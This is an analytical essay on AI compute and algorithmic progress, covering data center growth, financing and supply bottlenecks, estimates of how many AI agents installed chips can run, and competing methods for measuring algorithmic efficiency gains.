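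Data centers have also been getting large enough for much bigger runs. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. In September 2024 the record was 100,000 H100 equivalents, at xAI's Colossus 1. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, later reached about 700,000, and by November 2026 Colossus 2 in Tennessee held the record. A company that thought a huge run worthwhile could therefore raise its training compute sharply without waiting for new chips. Few sites outside the United States are nearly as large as these. Huawei's data center in Horinger, China, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

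Training runs can only usefully get so long. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On the current trend, companies will reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If everything else stayed the same, annual growth in training compute would then fall from 5x to about 3.6x. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips per run, and they have plenty of room to do so when runs are as small as most of Anthropic's.

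### What could slow the buildout

The companies buying the most AI hardware are spending nearly everything they earn. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would probably spend almost $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Some of this went to leases and power contracts for later years, and the total still did not buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a June projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending.

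Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for it. The largest part is $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not protect and the borrower repays last.

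Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2027, since lenders have already committed the money and will release most of it by that summer. The conclusion is less secure for later years, because Broadcom, the loan's guarantor, profits from selling AI hardware, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt both it and the borrower. Much depends on whether revenue keeps rising as it did in the year to August 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion over that period. If lenders lost confidence, the first signs would be higher interest rates and canceled orders. Chip sales would fall some quarters later, and growth in the installed stock would slow last.

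Chip manufacturing can limit the growth of computing power even when buyers have money. An AI chip consists of logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the data. Manufacturers join them in a difficult step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and packaging as the bottlenecks in 2025, with logic dies in better supply. Memory accounted for 63% of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.

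A manufacturing shortage and a loss of demand would both slow the growth of chip sales, but a shortage would raise the price of renting chips, while a loss of demand would lower it. The 30% rise in rental prices by May 2026 suggests a shortage.

Electricity would limit the stock in another way. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware if past growth continued. Chips can be sold before there is anywhere to plug them in, so a power shortage might not affect sales at first, but it would widen the gap between chips sold and chips running. That gap was already between 4 million and 8 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

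Local opposition to data centers would take even longer to appear in these series, because a town that refuses a permit today blocks a site that would have opened years later. Opposition would also have to be widespread to slow growth in the total installed stock, since a developer refused in one town may find another site. The debt for Anthropic's buildout, for example, covers data centers at five sites with several developers.

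### Why larger projects take longer

Each of these limits also makes projects take longer as they grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this alone will slow compute growth. A lead time is the time between planning a project and putting it to use:

| What the company has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
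| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. As lead times grow, investors wait longer to see those earnings, and growth slows. Longer lead times would matter little if investors paid for a thousandfold increase all at once.

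When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would explain only about two of the five years of delay. The rest comes from delays accumulating from stage to stage. The size of the slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether investors wait for results before paying for the next stage.

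AI companies and their lenders haven't waited much so far. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic's lenders arranged much of their financing before its revenue surged. Builders can also shorten lead times. xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days, while data centers of its size usually take one to two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be smaller than it estimated, and notes that companies could apply for permits before they have funding. But these examples all involve data centers. The strongest part of the argument is still untested, because the longest delays in the table come from building new chip factories, which become necessary at around $300 billion, several times what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

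A slowdown of this kind would affect a company's total stock of chips before its training runs. Epoch AI expected that companies could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. But that would leave a smaller share for experiments and customers, so researchers could feel the slowdown while the largest training runs were still growing at that rate.

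## Counting how much AI work the installed chips can run

Once a company has trained a model, it can run that model on every suitable chip it has, so its inference capacity grows as it adds chips, even if its next training run is no larger than the last. Capacity also grows when new chips are better suited to inference and when researchers find ways to do the same work with less computation.

### From chips to workers

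Two short formulas turn a number of chips into an amount of work:

agents running at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

human-equivalent labor = agents running at once × speed of each agent relative to a human

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* supplies most of the inputs for an example, based on OpenAI and its GPT-5 model in 2025:

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and used around 44% of them for inference, or 480,000.
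2. Those chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so they could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures for ChatGPT suggested about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion, which is 220 million tokens per second, or about 460 per chip.
3. Suppose each agent generates 50 tokens per second (this input is illustrative). OpenAI could then run 4.4 million agents at once.
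4. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Take 300,000. An agent generating 50 tokens per second produces 180,000 an hour, so it works at 0.6 times human speed.

The result is the work of about 2.6 million people at any moment. Agents can work around the clock, so this equals the work of almost 8 million people on eight-hour days. Epoch AI's own median estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

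Changing one input at a time shows where that enormous range comes from:

| Change to the example | Agents at once | Full-time human equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 million | 7.9 million |
| Each agent runs twice as fast, with the same total output | 2.2 million | 7.9 million |
| Chips generate 10 trillion tokens a day | 2.3 million | 4.2 million |
| Chips generate 100 trillion tokens a day | 23 million | 42 million |
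| An hour of human work takes 1 million tokens | 4.4 million | 2.4 million |
| An hour of human work takes 100,000 tokens | 4.4 million | 24 million |
| An hour of human work takes 30,000 tokens | 4.4 million | 79 million |

The last row assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, and that people think at 380 words per minute. The number of chips is the best-known input, since Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total stock spans less than a factor of two. How many tokens equal a given amount of human work is far less certain. An older method instead divides the FLOPs by the brain's estimated 10^15 per second, which gives only about 100,000 workers. Yudkowsky criticized Biological Anchors for relying on the same comparison between brains and chips.

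These figures count only work the model can do. OpenAI could not have replaced 8 million employees in 2025, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 would have failed at, no matter how many copies OpenAI ran.

### Faster agents or more of them

In the table, doubling each agent's speed leaves the total unchanged. Real chips behave that way only over a limited range, because of how they generate tokens. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results for the text the agent has already processed. If the chip runs many agents together, it can use one reading of the parameters for all of them.

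AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works through both extremes for a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, which it can read at 720 terabytes per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes. With some memory held in reserve, 11 terabytes remain for caches, enough for 440 agents with 20,000 tokens of text each. The chip must read the parameters and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, to generate one more token for every agent, so each agent generates 45 tokens per second. A thousand such chips run 440,000 agents.

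For maximum speed, the company could instead spread each copy of the model over ten chips and serve only ten agents with it. Each agent then runs 30 times faster, at 1,350 tokens per second, but the thousand chips support only 1,000 agents. Their total output falls by 93%, from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

Running fewer, faster agents can still be worthwhile when each step of a problem depends on the one before, because a single fast agent will finish sooner than hundreds of slow ones. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding parallel agents mainly saves time and soon stops helping on harder problems. Long tasks also use more memory, so fewer agents fit on each chip. If the cache grows in proportion to the text, a chip in this example would fit about 34 agents that each keep 262,000 tokens in context, down from 440.

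### Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6x

Because memory matters this much, a count of FLOPs understates what newer chips can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once under a standard workload, in which each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and each request adds about 1,000 more. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 can do the work of eight of the older H200s, though its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

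*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) combines the index with Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the amount of agent work that all chips sold to date could run grew 4.6x, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The Russian technology outlet iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x for the growth in agent capacity and reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, provided about 73% of that capacity but only half of the computing power.

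Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and growth in the total stock will gradually fall toward the growth rate of sales. For example, if the stock could run 100 agents in mid-2025 and 460 in mid-2026, that year's chips added capacity for 360. If the next year's chips add 3.3 times as much, the stock reaches about 1,650, which is growth of 3.6x. If they add only 2.5 times as much, growth drops to 3.0x. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller improvement. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's upcoming VR200 has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, which has eight times the capacity of an H200.

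The index describes hardware under ideal conditions. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. This gap matters a great deal for counting agents but less for the growth rate, which would be wrong only if the prediction were off by a different proportion for older chips.

The required speed of each agent may affect the growth rate more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, keeps every simulated agent active throughout, and requires systems to meet set targets for how quickly each agent gets its tokens. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents in this test and an H200 only 1.4, a ratio of about 41 instead of 8. The speed targets probably explain much of the difference,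 since a chip that can barely meet them can serve very few agents. Companies that want fast agents may therefore have gained more from the new chips than the 4.6x suggests.

The choice of model makes at least as much difference. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300 equivalents chipmakers could produce. If those chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fairly cheap model, they could support about 1.9 billion agents at once. With the most capable models, the same chips would support agents that together work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so this is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. At 57.5 DeepSeek agents per chip, these figures imply about 33 million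 GB300 equivalents, each running one to five agents of the most capable kind.

### AI 2027's workforce and Anthropic's

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. In the story, 200,000 AI copies together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, or 1.5 million top coders. Readers often misremember this as 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed. For early 2027, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* instead uses 300,000 copies thinking at about 20 times human speed. That is the thinking time of 6 million people, before subtracting anything for coordination or waiting on experiments.

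Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so the full number may be higher. The count is a tenth of the 300,000 that the Compute Forecast projected for about half a year later.

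Chip supply probably didn't limit Anthropic to 30,000 agents. At one to five agents per GB300, 30,000 agents need 6,000 to 30,000 chips. A GB300 does very roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, so that is 15,000 to 75,000 H100 equivalents, or 1% to 6% of the 1.2 million Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The company could have run several times as many agents by taking chips from other work. The Compute Forecast assumed that its leading company would use a similar share of its compute to run AI researchers, 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027, but with a much larger fleet and chips designed for inference.

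The larger difference is in what each agent can do. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) applies the same two factors of 30 to a superhuman coder as to a superhuman AI researcher. With 5% of its compute, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic reported. But Anthropic gave no comparable figure for speed, and it said Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured.

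### Falling prices and the part that comes from algorithms

Better methods also raise inference capacity, by getting the same result from a smaller model or fewer tokens. One way to see this is to track the lowest price of running a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Price of Progress* for tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year.

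Prices can fall without any gain in efficiency if competition forces sellers to accept lower profits. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they found an algorithmic improvement of about 3x a year. Combined with chips that offer 30% more computing power per dollar each year, this would lower prices about 4x a year. Shrinking profit margins presumably account for some of the rest of the 5x to 10x drop.

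Epoch AI finds that prices fall by 9x to 900x a year, depending on which score a researcher fixes. The top of that range is a very poor estimate of growth in capacity, because it applies to only a few scores and includes changes in profit margins.

Li's 4.6x figure for hardware growth holds the workload fixed, so it leaves out gains from better models. If it doesn't overlap with the 3x, the two can be multiplied, and the world's chips could run about 14 times as many agents of a fixed ability as a year earlier. In practice, companies use much of that gain to run better models instead of more copies of old ones.

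### What else needs the chips

Longer reasoning takes a share of any new capacity. A company whose capacity grows 4.6x could answer 4.6 times as many questions, or answer the same number with 4.6 times as much reasoning per question. The extra reasoning can make a product noticeably more capable without a new training run.

The Compute Forecast estimates how a leading company divides its fleet among competing uses, in what its authors call a best guess:

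| Use of compute | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 6% | 35% |
| AI agents doing research | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI | 2% | 4% |

Customers' share falls by more than half, but the fleet grows from 4 million to 15 million H100 equivalents, so customers still get about 1.7 times as much compute. The agents' share hardly rises, because the company would run short of compute for the experiments they propose if it ran more of them. But the low starting figure for experiments is doubtful. The forecast puts experiments at 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, while *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of the company's compute that year went to neither inference nor training runs. The two sources may classify some large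 trial runs differently, but those runs would have to account for a lot of compute to explain the gap.

Reinforcement learning uses more inference than the table suggests. The forecast assigns 60% of training compute in 2026 to post-training, or 24% of the whole fleet. Adding the 20% for generating data brings the total to 44%, well above the share for customers. Much of this compute goes to generating text, and in the forecast's example from 2024, GPT-4o produces about 16 tokens for each one good enough to keep. Chips that generate tokens faster also speed up this kind of training, so Li's 4.6x may be a better guide than the 2.6x to how much reinforcement learning the companies can do.

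How much capacity is left for research depends partly on demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A company that then moves chips from customers to research gives up revenue it needs for its next data center. By October, Li and Bye were asking whether supply might overtake demand. If only 20% of the coming compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, while leading developers are on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A glut would hurt later chip purchases, but in the meantime companies could give their idle chips to research agents.

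### What training runs leave out

Someone who tracked only the largest training runs would miss this growth. If training compute stayed flat for two years while the installed chips' capacity to run agents grew 3.6x and then 3.0x, the world could run almost 11 times as many agents by the end. If researchers then found a better training method, the resulting model could immediately be run in those numbers, provided it needed no more compute to run than current models. Installed compute that a new method could use immediately is called a compute overhang.

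More agents do not by themselves close the gap in the arrival formula, but they can bring the date forward if they speed up algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the capability gains in AI 2027, where the leading company makes no large pretraining runs in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume no increase in training compute between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, yet their median estimate for that period is about one year.

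## Measuring algorithmic progress

The base example used algorithmic progress of 3x a year, but published estimates run from below 2x to about 60x. With a gap of six orders of magnitude and compute growing 4x a year, superintelligence would arrive in 7.4 years if algorithmic progress is 1.6x a year and in 2.5 years if it is 60x.

Researchers get such different numbers partly because their data are poor and partly because they measure different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes collects the three estimates behind the base example to argue that their agreement means little. One covers pretraining, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

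Most methods require each model's training compute, capability and release date, but only the release date is easy to find.

### Regression on historical models

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, who collected data on 231 language models. For each model, they recorded the loss on held-out text, the scale of the training run and the date. They then fitted equations that predict loss from scale and date. When a newer model used less compute than an older one to reach the same loss, they attributed the difference to better methods.

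The study estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year (1.8x to 5.3x), or about 22,000x over roughly a decade. The study attributed only 5–40% of the total improvement in performance to better methods, and the rest to larger training runs.

The main weakness of the 2024 study is that compute and methods improved over the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. The equations also assume that everyone's methods are equally good at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), a review of the literature. Anthropic, for example, believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Ho cites researcher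 Parker Whitfill's argument that such differences could make the true rate of algorithmic progress as much as nine times slower, and calls the argument potentially devastating for the study. With updated data, the 95% interval has widened to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments can avoid having to disentangle old data. In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a working system and measure how much worse it gets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced modern components with older ones, such as an earlier optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

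Most of the modern components each made training less than 2x more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the full modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. At small scale, all the changes together made training 7.9x more efficient. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap, and combining separately measured gains overstates the total.

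For the innovations they had not tested, they used figures from earlier work. They allowed 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3x for better training data and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the innovations they had tested, these gains come to about 76x. The historical estimate of the same progress is 22,000x, which is 290 times larger.

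Gundlach and colleagues closed most of the gap by repeating the comparison at different scales. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that an LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, but 29x as much for a harder one. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage keeps growing. They then extrapolated the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

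| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7x |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |
| Historical estimate | 22,000x |
| Still unexplained | 6.5x |

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others published rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text, but the rules gave too little to text. DeepMind's researchers corrected the balance in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The error had little effect at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but it wasted a lot of compute as training runs grew.

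The unexplained 6.5x could come from better data, from many small innovations that nobody tested, or from errors in the extrapolation. Extrapolation error is a serious possibility because, as Ho points out, all the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. The curve therefore extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a small mistake in its slope would change the 352x a lot. Few researchers have tried to optimize LSTMs at scale, and a well-tuned one might do better. The largest number in the table is therefore also the least certain. The finding that the small changes had small effects seems much safer because it doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

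### Gains that grow with compute

An innovation is scale-dependent if it reduces the compute needed by a larger factor in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. A company that adopted the method and then only bought more chips would appear to become more efficient every year.

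The measured rate then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer each year and changes nothing else. The efficiency of its models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress against that second baseline is zero. A rate measured from a 2012 baseline can therefore be accurate and still be a poor measure of how much today's researchers are adding.

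Davidson thinks this matters less inside AI companies, which probably compare a new method with one from a few months earlier. Training runs don't grow much in a few months, so little of the measured gain can come from scale. That seems right if the companies do measure this way, but they have not published the data that would show it.

Scale dependence also links algorithmic progress to compute growth. If training runs stopped growing, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too. Researchers could still invent new methods, but they might find them harder to recognize, because a method that helps only at large scale looks unpromising in a small experiment. Developers with little compute have also gained far less than the headline figure from a decade of research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress could amount to only 20x,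 less than the 32x that ten years of Moore's law would give.

The explanation fits the years up to 2023 better than the years since. Epoch AI observes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. A method that needs ever larger runs can't explain that improvement, and better data is a more likely cause.

### Capability indices

A regression on pretraining loss does not capture whatever reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Zvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of the company's progress in those years came after pretraining.

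Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore measured progress with a capability index. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The calculation has three steps:

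1. Find *k* from models that differ only in compute. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, and three generations gave an average *k* of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 to the score.
2. Use this *k* to work out *b* for other models, leaving out those known to be copies of larger ones. Among the models that set new records, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.
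3. Convert that rise into compute. A gain of 0.297 is worth *e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6x.

So their central estimate is 6x a year. It rises to 9x if they instead follow the models with the best methods at each level of compute, including small models that set no capability records.

The 6x estimate has a range of 1x to 50x, mostly because *k* comes from only twelve models. Llama 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4x, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20x. A lower *k* means that compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. They also hold *k* fixed over time, which rules out scale dependence by assumption.

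Post-training is another problem, because the index includes the gains from reinforcement learning while most of the compute figures leave out the compute used to produce them. Some of what looks like better methods may therefore be extra compute that nobody outside the company can see.

In the same data, the best models gained 0.55 a year, and about 0.3 of that would have happened with training compute held fixed. By this rough measure, better methods accounted for a little over half of the progress.

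### Catching up with an older model

All of these estimates are attempts to measure how much the best models gain from better methods. Researchers use a separate term, catch-up progress, for how quickly it becomes cheaper to train a model as good as one that already exists. Catch-up progress affects how many companies or countries can soon afford a given capability.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, measures catch-up progress almost directly. It takes a fixed score on Artificial Analysis' index, finds each model that reached that score with less training compute than any before it, and draws a line through them. The slope is the catch-up rate for that score. Repeating this for different scores, with models from 2023 to 2025, gives a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of 57×, rounded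 to 60× in the title.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate how this happens. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40x reduction per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it writes so much more text that it costs more to run than the larger one.

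One reader objected that two inefficient models account for the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have reached their scores through sheer compute, so any efficient model that later matched them would look like a large algorithmic advance. The MIRI author reran the analysis without either model. The average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the reader accepted that the objection was wrong as stated.

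The worry behind it is still reasonable. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, with a similar score and far less estimated compute, and nobody thinks methods improved that much in a week. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times a year. The gap mostly reflects differences between the two companies rather than a month of progress.

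Outliers of this kind affect the average much more than the median. At one score, the fitted line gives almost 30,000x a year. Excluding that score alone would lower the weighted average from 57x to about 25x, so 16x to 25x seems easier to defend than 60x. The author estimates 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. The objecting reader's forecast for a particular model implies about 13x over the following year, which is fairly close to the author's estimate.

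### One pair of models, two rates

Suppose the best model of one year uses 10^25 FLOP and scores 100 on some index. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute would add 10 points if methods stayed the same. A year later, a company uses the same amount of compute with newer methods, and its model scores 105. How fast did methods improve?

To measure progress at the frontier, ask what the old methods would have needed to reach 105. They would have needed half an order of magnitude more compute, so the rate is 3.2x. To measure catch-up, ask how little compute the new methods need to reach 100. This depends on how quickly their scores drop in smaller training runs:

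| Points the new methods gain per tenfold compute | Compute they need to score 100 | Catch-up rate | Frontier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^24 FLOP | 10x | 3.2x |
| 10 | 10^24.5 FLOP | 3.2x | 3.2x |
| 20 | 10^24.75 FLOP | 1.8x | 3.2x |

The two rates agree only in the middle row, where compute helps the new and old methods equally. This is the usual assumption in regressions and capability indices. In the last row, the scale-dependent case, the new methods do relatively better in large runs, as Transformers did compared with LSTMs.

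The first row is probably closer to how catch-up works now, largely because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but someone has to train the larger model first, and the small model's total doesn't include that compute. Distillation alone also doesn't produce a better model than the original.

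Followers have other advantages. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They can read about techniques that already work, buy similar training tasks more cheaply, or hear about ideas from people at American companies. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow in this way.

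The arrival formula requires a frontier rate. A forecaster who uses a catch-up rate of 16x or more is making a mistake, because catch-up rates apply only to capabilities that already exist, and superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

### Public speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun provides data on algorithmic progress without requiring guesses about compute. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss on a standard collection of text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. The model can have at most 124 million active parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. Every record comes with its design and training curve. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup.

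If that gain took about two years, the rate is nearly 6x a year. But Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, calculates only 1.6x a year from almost the same total. The competition began with a model much like GPT-2, so Gundlach uses its results to represent everything researchers learned between 2019 and 2026, and spreads a gain of roughly 30x over seven years. This seems the better way to estimate a long-run rate, because volunteers who start from a 2019 design can use years of existing research at once, which they can't be expected to repeat.

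The speedrun rules also fix the training data. Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would raise the total to around 300x, or 2.2x a year. Making the chips do the same arithmetic faster contributed only about 1.1x to the speedup, and the rest came from needing fewer operations.

The 1.6x is close to the 1.58x a year between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues found in their earlier experiments with small training runs. The match is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the implied total gain is 2.85x from the experiments and 6.77x from the speedrun.

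The speedrun's obvious weakness is that its models are tiny. Contestants also tune everything to one target. The competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. The speedrun also can't capture innovations that help only in large runs. It is most useful as evidence about the steady accumulation of small improvements, and it suggests that these alone do not produce progress of 3x a year.

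### What counts as an algorithm

Byrnes thinks most of the large estimates count things that are not really algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he grants that the Transformer was a major advance and that the Chinchilla correction helped. Apart from those, he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts the rest of the measured gains down to other causes:

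- **Data.** Companies pay experts to write training material, filter out bad text and have strong models generate examples. The learning algorithm can stay the same.
- **Distillation.** Each new generation of large models makes better teachers for small ones, which Byrnes thinks explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality.
- **One-off optimizations.** Engineers can make a training program use its chips more fully, perhaps 20 times more efficiently if the first version was careless. But no program can use more than 100% of a chip, so these gains cannot keep compounding.

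Optimizations can also be counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, and finds that the larger system achieves only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They might record this as a 1.5x algorithmic improvement, but from outside, the company just has more chips running at the old efficiency. A forecaster who multiplies the 1.5x by the growth in chips counts the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure of about 4x a year includes some gains of this kind, but admits to having no experience training language models.

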